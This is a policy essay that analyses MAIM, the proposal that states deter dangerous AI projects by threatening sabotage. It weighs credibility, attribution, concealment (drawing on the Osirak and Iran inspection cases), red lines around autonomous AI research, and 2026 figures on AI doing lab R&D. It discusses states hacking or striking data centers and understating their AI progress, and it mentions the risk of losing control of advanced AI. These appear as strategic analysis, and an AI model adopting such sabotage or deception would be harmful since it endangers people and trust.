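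These exercises are weak evidence about engineering, because the organizers decide how much damage an attack does, but somewhat better evidence about how people react. MIRI calls the resulting dynamic stable, but it is stable only in the sense that both sides have got used to being robbed.

The evidence on whether governments would be willing to act is more favorable to MAIM. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game about the AI race in which teams play governments and other key actors. The game's developers report that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and that this worry has grown over time. However, players don't face the consequences of a real war, so they may be more willing to start one than governments would be.

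### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call a commitment credible if adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. Game theorists usually use a stricter definition, which requires that following through be rational when the time comes. Suppose China threatens to sabotage the next big American AI project and the Americans build it anyway. China's leaders must then choose between an attack that risks war and inaction that risks American domination. If they would prefer inaction, and the Americans know this, the original threat would do very little to deter the project.

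Wildeford and Delaney think China might well choose not to sabotage an American AI project. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and a missile attack on a data center would presumably be a greater provocation. The United States could therefore discourage the sabotage meant to deter its AI project, especially if it committed in advance to massive retaliation. Chinese leaders already know what a nuclear war would do to them, whereas domination by a superintelligent America is speculative.

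In a critique for RAND, Rehman and colleagues observe that a state trailing in AI may gladly sacrifice its own program to destroy the leader's. If China wrecks American data centers and the United States retaliates against Chinese ones, both lose their projects, but the United States loses the better one. This makes the trailing state's threat more believable. It also means that the leader can't deter an attack by threatening the rival's AI program, and would have to threaten something else. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it can't otherwise compete. Such a country can make a believable threat but has very little AI development to give up in return, which is a problem for anyone hoping that mutual sabotage will lead to a treaty.

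Supporters of MAIM hope that states can overcome doubts about their willingness to retaliate by announcing it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls on the United States to make clear that a destabilizing AI project will provoke retaliation, and to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programs. Announcing a threat makes it more embarrassing to back down. But Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might mistake a serious one for a bluff.

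Delaney answers that each step up the escalation ladder would make the next more believable. But states already hack one another constantly, so the United States might mistake the first few attacks for routine hacking. The same commenter on Delaney's review put the chance that China would use the lower rungs at about 95%, and the chance that it would go as far as direct strikes at about 20%. The commenter also thought that low-level sabotage could give American hawks a controlled way to retaliate, since they could hack China harder without asking for a war. If so, escalation is less likely, but the threat of something worse is also harder to believe.

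It is also uncertain whether the United States would be willing to carry out its threats. RAND ran exercises that asked participants how the country should respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who saw a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, and that carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. A threat is less credible when the government can carry it out only by bypassing its own procedures.

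Escalation could also begin with a mistake. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The incident did not involve sabotage of AI projects, but if one bad report about a ship can bring the two countries that close to a clash, leaders have good reason to worry about the consequences of a fire at a data center.

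### Bargaining with an anonymous attacker

Wildeford and Delaney also worry that attacks could be hard to attribute. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and an attack by a swarm of autonomous systems might have no obvious operator.

Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that developers will be careful anyway, but it is hard to bargain with an attacker you can't identify. If an American company lost three training runs in a row, it might suspect China but be unable to rule out Russia, a disgruntled employee or a bug. Even if the president were willing to slow American AI development in exchange for an end to the attacks, it wouldn't be clear whom to negotiate with. Stuxnet, for example, slowed Iran's enrichment, but neither of its alleged creators claimed it, so neither publicly told Iran what would make the attacks stop.

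An attacker who wants a concession has to reveal itself, which invites retaliation. Chinese diplomats might reduce that risk by privately hinting to their American counterparts that China was responsible while denying it in public. This would also let the United States back down quietly. Delaney suggests that an American government could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety worries, to avoid being accused of giving in to blackmail. Such an understanding might hold for a while, but it would be difficult to turn into a public treaty.

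### When would leaders attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out to analyze when leaders would be tempted to use force over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an AI newsletter, quotes a later version of the work from RAND. It considers four variables:

- What shift in the balance of power leaders expect.
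- How well the available ways of preventing that shift would work.
- What those methods would cost.
- How inevitable a conflict with the rival looks, including a conflict in which the rival grows stronger and makes extreme demands.

The danger is greatest when leaders think that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, countries that are behind can expect to catch up, so they have less reason to attack. Clark concludes that a lot depends on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning that they believe the more dramatic predictions.

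Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a preventive war is more likely to start as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, reaches the same result for preventive attacks.

MAIM relies on the trailing country to make a believable threat against the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a country that already has AGI is the one more tempted to attack, to keep others from getting it. Threats might still produce an agreement, but the leader would dictate its terms. The weaker country would be giving up its chance to catch up, so it would have a strong reason to cheat.

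RAND's recommendation to make data centers dispersed, hardened and redundant also conflicts with MAIM's advice to keep them exposed. These measures would make a preventive attack harder and less effective. A government that adopts them reduces the danger of war but also removes much of its rival's leverage.

Patell and Guest say that experts differ dramatically on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Some of the gap is probably due to the two sides having different kinds of conflict in mind. A hacker who quietly ruins a training run has carried out sabotage in MAIM's sense, but few people would call that a war. Someone could therefore expect frequent hacking and very little bombing without contradicting themselves.

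### Would the cost outweigh the prize?

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the gain from continuing as almost limitless, which makes it hard for any threatened harm to outweigh it. MIRI argues that delay alone would not deter a state on its way to world dominance, and that states relying on MAIM would have to resort to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose that a successful project is worth V to a government, that the attempt costs C, and that sabotage stops it with probability s. Leaving aside any wider retaliation, the project is worth attempting as long as

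(1 − s) × V > C.

If leaders think the prize is worth ten times the project's cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time to make the project look like a bad investment. If they think it is worth a hundred times the cost, that threshold rises to 99%.

Governments don't usually reason in terms of expected value, and MIRI allows that states are often risk-averse. A leader may refuse to spend an enormous sum on a project that will probably fail, even if its expected value is positive. But a leader who fears that foreign domination is imminent may take a gamble that would normally look insane. MIRI says uncertainty could make states either more or less willing to gamble, which is probably correct.

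The target also has to respond to losses as a single actor would, and the United States may not. Private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI. MIRI suggests that the government may let them continue because it fears that any interference would spoil the country's chance of winning. Delaney expects Washington to take more control if Chinese attacks begin. Even then, conceding under threat would look weak, and a president might lose more support by slowing down than by losing some data centers.

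Relying on fear of domination has a deeper problem. China's threat to attack is credible only if its leaders believe that superintelligence would be decisive enough to justify the risk. But if American leaders also believe it would be decisive, they will be very reluctant to accept a demand to stop.

Fear of losing control of the AI makes the project less valuable to the country building it, without giving rivals less reason to interfere. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theoretic paper from RAND, is consistent with this. Mutual sabotage emerges as the dominant equilibrium of the race, but the model then adds cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation. So the shared danger, more than the sabotage, seems to give the players something to agree on.

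Delaney thinks China might offer mutual restraint, and that offer would also help. The United States would then give up a lead without accepting defeat, so a smaller threat might be enough.

### What Delaney's 25% means

Delaney estimates a 25% chance that MAIM's dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. He gets this figure by multiplying the chances that China fears losing its power (0.7), that it attacks effectively (0.6) and that the United States backs down (0.6).

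Changing one input at a time moves the result quite a lot.

| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China is almost sure that it would lose its power | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 32% |
| China mostly doubts it | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 11% |
| China is very likely to attack effectively | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 38% |
| China is unlikely to | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 8% |
| The United States is very likely to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 38% |
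| The United States is unlikely to | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 8% |

Raising any one of Delaney's estimates to 100% would still leave MAIM's overall chance of working below 50%, so someone who thinks it will probably work has to be more optimistic than Delaney about at least two of the steps.

The commenter who expected China to use the lower rungs gave higher probabilities for all three steps: 90%, 95% and 70%, which gives about 60% for low-level sabotage. The commenter's total for extreme measures was about 17%, although replacing the 95% with the stated 20% for direct strikes gives about 13%. Another commenter was much more skeptical about the first step, arguing that senior Chinese officials might find superintelligence too outlandish to risk a war over, and that Chinese technology executives will always be willing to tell them that China is only slightly behind.

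Delaney says he treats the three premises as "largely independent", but he doesn't strictly need that assumption. He defines the second probability as conditional on the first premise being true, and the third as conditional on the first two, so they can be multiplied whether or not the premises are independent. The assumption matters only if the numbers are really standalone guesses. In that case, the probability that all three premises are true could be anywhere from zero to 60%, depending on how they are correlated.

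The last two steps probably go together, because China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to back down. Suppose the American government is equally likely to be timid or stubborn. A timid government backs down 90% of the time and a stubborn one 30%, for an average of 60%. If China can tell which it faces, and launches effective attacks 90% of the time against a timid government and 30% against a stubborn one, the probability of both steps happening rises from 36% to 45%. Multiplying by 0.7 gives roughly 32% instead of 25%.

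Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the first two premises already give a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of that delay. The third premise adds that the United States backs down. The 25% figure is therefore better read as the chance that China's attacks work and the United States then backs down, which is more useful for assessing the prospects of a treaty. It leaves out cases in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race. Even if half the cases in which the United States backed down after an attack led to a formal agreement, which is a generous guess, the chance of getting a treaty this way would be about 13%.

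### Are costs enough to win concessions?

MAIM's defenders can accept most of these criticisms and still say that sabotage is useful, since it only has to make racing slower, more expensive and less attractive. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender counts stealing a rival's model weights as a maiming attack because the theft narrows the gap between the two countries.

This is a good argument that sabotage would change behavior, but a weaker one that it would produce concessions, because a government can respond to sabotage in several ways. It can improve its security, spread its chips over more sites, move them underground, or retaliate. Negotiating is attractive only if it is less burdensome than these and if the attacks would then stop. The second condition is hard to meet with the kind of sabotage that states are most likely to use. China has plenty of reasons to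 hack American AI companies with or without a treaty, so the United States might make concessions and still be hacked.

Theft raises a similar problem. If China can keep up by stealing American models, it has less to fear from an American lead and less need for an agreement. The United States might be less eager to race if China stole every advance, or it might just improve its security.

The commenter who gave low-level sabotage a 60% chance doesn't expect it to lead to a deal. The forecast is for a few years of persistent hacking that delays superintelligence without any mutual commitment to slow down. The arrangement would then break down, either because training becomes cheap enough to do at a secret site or because the defenders get too good at keeping intruders out.

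Threats could still win smaller concessions. A government that has lost a few training runs might agree to open a hotline or discuss which projects alarm the other side, since it gives up little by doing so. Threats might also be enough to persuade leaders who already fear losing control of their own AI and are looking for an excuse to slow down. Admitting foreign inspectors to the most important data centers is a much bigger concession, and a government that has just learned how exposed its data centers are may prefer to hide the next one.

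## Do sabotage threats reward states for hiding their AI projects?

If a rival threatens to sabotage any AI project that looks dangerous, a government planning a large project could respond by making it harder to find. The government could also spread the work over many ordinary-looking sites, protect the hardware with concrete and better security, or build in the open and lie about how well the research is going. Each of these lowers the chance of an attack without requiring the government to give up the project.

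The threat of sabotage complicates treaty-making because a country that declares its chips and data centers also gives its rivals a list of targets. If it declares them honestly and the talks then collapse, its rivals still have the list. Even a country with no interest in building superintelligence has this worry, unless it trusts its rivals to recognize that its data centers are harmless.

But the threat of sabotage also gives a government with a harmless project a reason to prove that it is harmless, so that nobody attacks it by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this incentive when they argue that the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections. Sabotage threats could therefore increase or reduce openness, depending largely on whether a government that opens up can expect its rival not to sabotage it afterwards.

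### Why AI progress is hard to see

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that monitoring a rival's AI progress would be difficult even if nobody were hiding anything, citing four separate problems.

Satellites and spies can most easily count chips, computing power and data centers, but these are only rough guides to how capable a country's AI is. A better algorithm, a new model architecture or a more efficient way of using data could matter just as much, and satellites can't see any of them. Arnold gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies spent on their leading systems. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, even though DeepSeek had been publishing its research and wasn't trying very hard to hide.

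Fast AI progress makes this worse, because spies need time to find out what a laboratory has done and governments need time to decide whether to believe them. If a breakthrough turned into a decisive lead within days, sabotage would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That leaves plenty of time to launch a cyberattack, but perhaps not enough to gather evidence, check it, and then escalate step by step. A government that fears being late will also act on weaker evidence. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike and therefore wants to strike first.

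The work is also spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, plus several in allied European countries. China can probably spy on American projects more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because American companies have been careless about security, while Chinese companies work closely with a state that faces few limits on watching its own people. The United States can partly make up for this by examining the models that some Chinese companies release openly, but the worrying models are the ones still in development.

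Finally, spying on an AI project is hard to distinguish from stealing from it. An intruder who gets far enough into a laboratory to judge how close it is to superintelligence can also copy its methods. The victim can't tell whether the intruder came only to look, and would be unwise to assume so. So a government might be willing to let its rival know how far along it is and still do everything it can to keep the rival's spies out. MAIM works better if states tolerate some spying for the sake of stability, and Arnold considers it an open question whether they would.

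Arnold also expects governments to spread false information that understates their progress. He calls this rational, since a country that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged. He considers MAIM a necessary starting point and wants to repair it by tracking more indicators, including algorithms, talent and energy. This would help against a rival whose progress is merely hard to assess, but less against one that is lying, because a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a power plant.

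### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

A government that can't see a rival's AI projects clearly can attack a harmless one or ignore a dangerous one. A hypothetical example shows how often a perfectly sensible government would attack a harmless project.

Say that losing the race would cost a country 100, in whatever units its leaders use, and that a strike would cost it 20, including the likely retaliation. Let p be the probability that a rival's project is about to produce a decisive lead. Waiting costs 100 × p on average. If a strike always works, it costs 20 whatever the project turns out to be. The country therefore attacks when

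100 × p > 20,

which means whenever it thinks the danger is more than 20% likely. At that threshold it believes that the project is probably harmless and is just about willing to attack anyway. If its estimates are accurate, four strikes in five at the threshold hit a harmless project. Nobody in this example is paranoid. The leaders simply think that losing would be five times as bad as a strike.

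The threshold rises with the harm an attack could bring on the attacker. If a quiet hack would do 1 unit of harm, it is worth trying whenever the chance that the target is dangerous is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 hacks in 100 would hit something harmless, such as an AI office assistant. A missile strike that might start a nuclear war could do 80 units of harm, so a government would wait until it was 80% sure. It would then attack fewer harmless projects, but it may wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

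Concealment increases both kinds of error. Suppose the government with the 20% threshold examines 100 foreign projects over several years, and 10 of them are dangerous.

| How much rivals hide | Dangerous projects attacked | Harmless projects attacked | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| A good deal | 6 | 18 | 4 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When rivals hide little, 12 projects look suspicious and 9 of them are dangerous. When rivals hide a lot, some dangerous projects look innocent, and many innocent ones look suspicious because they also have guards, cover stories and unexplained chip deliveries. In that case, 24 projects look suspicious and only 6 of them are dangerous. The government still attacks all 24 because 25% is above the threshold.

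If rivals hide everything, all the projects look alike. The government gives each of the 100 a 10% chance of being dangerous, attacks none of them, and misses the ten that are dangerous. But this result depends on the government's initial estimate. If it thought 30 of the 100 were dangerous, it would attack every project it could find.

Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a more dangerous case. A state hides its most advanced work, so its rival wrongly concludes that the work is happening in a particular data center and considers firing missiles at it, which risks nuclear escalation. They don't consider this a decisive argument against deterrence, because an unrestrained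 race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

False alarms would also encourage more hiding. A country that loses a harmless data center to sabotage learns that being harmless didn't protect it.

### What Iraq did after Osirak

Iraq is a well-studied case of how a country reacts to a preventive strike. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to study the effects of Israel's destruction of the reactor in 1981. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but it also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Although that program was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

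For a treaty, the loss of visibility matters at least as much as the delay. Osirak was a large reactor that Iraq had bought from France and opened to inspectors. Its replacement was a secret uranium enrichment effort. According to The American Conservative's opinion piece *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found a much bigger effort than they had expected. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal that published Braut-Hegghammer's study, lists a false sense of security among the possible consequences of such attacks. This seems right, because a government that has just destroyed the facility it was worried about has less reason to keep looking.

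Iraq never got a bomb, as defenders of the raid can point out, but it took a war over Kuwait to stop the second program, and Israel could hardly have planned on that war. A better defense is that Saddam Hussein might have started a secret program in the 1980s even without the raid, since Iraq was fighting Iran at the time, though there is no way to know whether he would have.

### What Iran has shown inspectors since June 2025

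Iran is a more recent but less clear-cut case, because it was already hiding things before Israel and the United States bombed it. In February 2021 it ended the wider access it had given the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Still, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), before the bombing inspectors had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. They haven't been able to verify any of it since.

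Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, the day the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

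Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency by law in July 2025, let inspectors back into the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August, and agreed on new procedures with the agency in Cairo in September. It declared the Cairo agreement over on November 20, the same day the agency's board demanded that it account for its uranium.

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had visited none of the eight declared facilities that the bombing had hit and 12 of the 13 that it had missed. The thirteenth was a power plant in the early stages of construction. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections because of the fighting. It returned to Bushehr in June and September, but not to the other undamaged sites.

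Iran says it is refusing inspections because of the attacks. In November 2026 it told the UN nuclear agency that talks about monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States sits on the agency's board and would learn what the inspectors found. Iran later said it had no solid guarantee that this information "would not be used for further attacks", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. At the end of the month the head of Iran's atomic energy organization ruled out inspections for as long as the agency refused to condemn the attacks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Refuses IAEA Inspections Until Attacks on Nuclear Facilities Are Condemned* (2026).

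The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling, and they may well be right. A country hiding its uranium would make the same argument about targeting that Iran does, although the argument is reasonable and a country with nothing to hide could make it too. The bombed sites were also the most sensitive ones, so Iran might have kept inspectors away from them anyway. It is therefore hard to say how much of the secrecy the bombing caused, but it at least gave a secretive government a very good excuse.

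Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to get nuclear weapons, but that a country with enough knowledge can rebuild, according to Daily Sabah's *UN watchdog urges Iran to allow overdue uranium verification*. Someone who mainly wants delay might consider the strikes worthwhile, but they left anyone trying to negotiate a limit on Iran's uranium worse off, because the inspectors no longer know where it is.

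### How far the comparison with data centers goes

Iran's fear of handing information to an attacker would apply to AI with very little change. If China let inspectors into its largest data centers, it would want to know who would read their notes. Similar knowledge would also survive a strike, and it would be easier to preserve for AI. Iran has to store its uranium somewhere, but the owner of a trained AI model can keep copies of the file in several cities.

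The International Atomic Energy Agency's satellite pictures of Iran show vehicles at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and activity at the bombed enrichment plants, but the agency can't tell what the activity is for. An outsider looking at a giant data center has the same difficulty, so an AI developer only has to hide what goes on inside, not the building itself.

The comparison with Iraq is poor in other respects. Iraq could spend ten years on a clumsy secret program, but a country racing for superintelligence would lose if it did that. AI companies also have customers, investors and employees who change jobs, which makes complete secrecy harder than it was for a dictatorship's weapons program.

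The balance of power is also different, because Israel could bomb Iraq without fearing much retaliation, whereas the United States and China could each do the other terrible damage. Most sabotage between them would probably be covert hacking, and states would naturally respond by improving computer security and saying less about their projects, which doesn't require building underground. The nuclear cases are therefore decent evidence about how governments treat inspectors after an attack, but weaker evidence that threats alone would make states hide their AI projects.

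### Would states hide their AI projects anyway?

MAIM's defenders have a good answer to the most literal form of the objection, that states will bury their data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground can take three to five times as long as building normally, and that such a project would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be nearly impossible. A rival could also sabotage the site during the years of construction, so a government in a hurry would choose to build underground only if it were very frightened.

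They worry that even rumors of fortification could alarm a rival, so they want formal understandings against it. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. Such an understanding seems sensible for bunkers, but it is harder to apply to computer security, which companies also need to protect themselves from ordinary thieves.

Cost deters states and companies much less from lying about their progress than from building hidden facilities. A company can understate its progress by delaying a release or leaving its best results out of a paper. It loses some revenue and prestige but doesn't have to build anything. The size of AI projects also won't always reveal them, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better hardware and distributed training to eventually make big data centers unnecessary. The defenders'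 reply therefore gets weaker each year, though MAIM only has to last until something better replaces it.

Hendrycks and Khoja's point that refusing transparency reveals a state's intentions holds only if harmless projects are willing to open up. In the same example of 100 projects, 10 of them dangerous, suppose all 10 refuse inspection. If only 5 of the harmless projects also refuse, a project that refuses has a 67% chance of being dangerous. If 60 of the harmless projects refuse, because they have trade secrets to protect or don't want to help anyone choose targets, that chance is only 14%, barely higher than the 10% chance for any project before inspections were requested.

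The argument therefore depends on some states opening their projects to inspection first. Each harmless project that opens up makes the remaining refusals look more suspicious, which pressures the next state to open its own. But the first few states have to believe that opening up is safe. Iran shows how this process can stall, since Western powers treat its refusal as evidence of bad intentions while Iran presents it as self-defense. Inspections that reveal less might help start the process, if anyone can design them.

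The most important reply is that states would be secretive whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could plausibly lead to early or miscalculated escalation, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this. They are largely right. Companies guard their methods from competitors, armed forces keep their work secret, and a government that feared Chinese or American hackers would tighten security with or without a deterrence policy. If rivals are going to sabotage one another anyway, as MAIM's proponents predict, much of the incentive to hide already exists.

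However, racing and the threat of attack give states reasons to hide different things. A competitor in a race wants to protect its methods but often likes to show off its size. AI companies announce enormous data centers to impress investors and recruits, and a government that wants to look like the leader has little reason to stop them. A credible threat of sabotage makes such announcements dangerous. It gives governments a reason to hide where their chips are, how many they have and how quickly the work is going. A treaty would need states to declare these things, though it would probably not need them to disclose their methods.

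Official adoption of MAIM would somewhat strengthen the incentive to hide AI projects. Every laboratory would learn what to disguise from a published warning that an intelligence recursion will trigger sabotage, and if a government rehearsed attacks on data centers, the danger would look more real to their owners. Adoption would probably have little effect on the largest data centers in the next few years, because they are so hard to hide, but it could considerably affect what companies and governments admit about the work inside them.

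MAIM could still reduce concealment overall if states that threatened sabotage also made a believable promise not to sabotage any project that opened up and stayed within the rules. A threat gives a rival a reason to comply only if complying makes the rival safer. Hendrycks and Khoja have described the threat in far more detail than the promise.

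## Do sabotage threats give negotiators a limit to agree on?

A promise to leave rule-abiding projects alone means little until both governments know what the rules are. In the original MAIM proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect to lose its AI project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. That threat might well make a government cautious, but it depends on the rival's opinion, and negotiators need a limit that both sides would recognize. Critics doubt that AI progress offers one.

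### Why some limits are easier to keep than others

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people settle on the same answer when they can't talk to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not arranged a place or time. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. Noon is a better choice than 11:40 only because each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such answers focal points.

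Schelling thought that enemies limit their wars in much the same way. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other's armies in the Second World War. He argued that "no gas" is a limit anyone can understand, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom.

Schelling's best-known example is the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, the subject of his Nobel lecture in 2005. The rule covers all nuclear weapons, even though the smallest warheads are weaker than a large conventional bombing raid. Schelling thought the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was real because everyone believed in it, whereas John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, considered it false in 1953 and wanted to get rid of it. Nuclear weapons differ from others in kind, and a government that fired even one small nuclear shell would find no equally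 obvious place to stop afterwards.

Focal points still matter when the parties can talk. A negotiator who makes concessions has to convince the other side that they will stop somewhere, and this is easier at a conspicuous point. For example, if a negotiator demands an even split and then accepts 47%, the other side will soon offer 45%.

### Progress by small steps

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the word "destabilizing" for the projects that deserve sabotage, but the word describes an effect on the balance of power rather than anything an engineer does. The same training run might be destabilizing if the rival is a year behind and harmless if the rival is level. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and sees no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. MIRI considers MAIM's main flaw to be the lack of a clear red line that outsiders can monitor.

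A developer can exploit this by advancing in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Schelling illustrated it with a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with both feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single movement clearly breaks the rule.

Take the earlier example, in which a country would lose 100 if it lost the race and 20 if it launched a strike. Suppose its rival gets to superintelligence in 25 equal steps, each adding 4 to the country's expected loss. No single step justifies a strike, but a sensible government would add them up and attack at the sixth, when the total reaches 24. But the sixth step looks just like the fifth, which the government tolerated. If the rival thinks each step adds only 2, it expects to get through ten of them safely, so the government attacks when the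 rival believes the total is only 12.

The escalation ladder is a partial answer, because a government can respond to a rival's small steps with small acts of sabotage. This should slow the rival, but the rival learns only that each step brings retaliation. Negotiators would still have no particular step to write down as the last one allowed.

### Can a country reach the danger without crossing the line?

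*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes one limit that seems to mark a difference in kind. It distinguishes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans, from today's AI-assisted research. "No research without humans" has some of the simplicity of "no gas" as a limit in war.

The first three conditions on MIRI's checklist are that nobody can bypass the red line, rivals can monitor it and governments can communicate it clearly. A red line at recursion, where AI develops better AI without people, may not meet the first condition because a company could get much of the speed while keeping a few people in charge. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future that Anthropic thinks is probably coming,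 in which people still choose the research directions and judge the results, but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would not have crossed the line, but its rivals would have nearly as much to fear as if it had.

An Anthropic experiment published in April 2026 suggests how small the human role in AI research can become. The company gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how far they closed the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, though humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric,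 and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A government looking for a reason to attack could call this autonomous research, and the company would cite the human-written rubric to dispute that.

A limit on autonomous research would also permit OpenAI's plans. Its September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, sets the aim of building by March 2028 an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. If supervision is enough to make research non-autonomous, a company could comply by having one employee approve whatever the AI proposes.

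MIRI also worries that a recursion is about the last point at which a rival could react. The distance between acceptable use, such as AI that writes software on its own, and a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal might be very short. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take long enough for rivals to disrupt it. But they concede that it might be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, in which case they would want earlier lines with wider safety margins.

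### What a rival could have known in 2026

Two leading American companies published figures in 2026 on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes tracking AI's share of the work, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. In August, the company rated its model Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, and rated none of the work as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). The share was under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work.

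OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

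On average, Anthropic's figure rose by about four percentage points a month, and OpenAI's figure for the shorter tasks rose by about three. It seems very unlikely that any government would go to war over a four-point increase.

Governments would also argue about the measurements. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, and had Claude investigate how much of the work in each was done by AI. A separate Claude model then assigned the ratings. A Chinese negotiator would probably not accept ratings from an American company's own AI, even though this may be a sensible way to handle so many tasks.

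Outside experts with unusual access did not get a precise answer either. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

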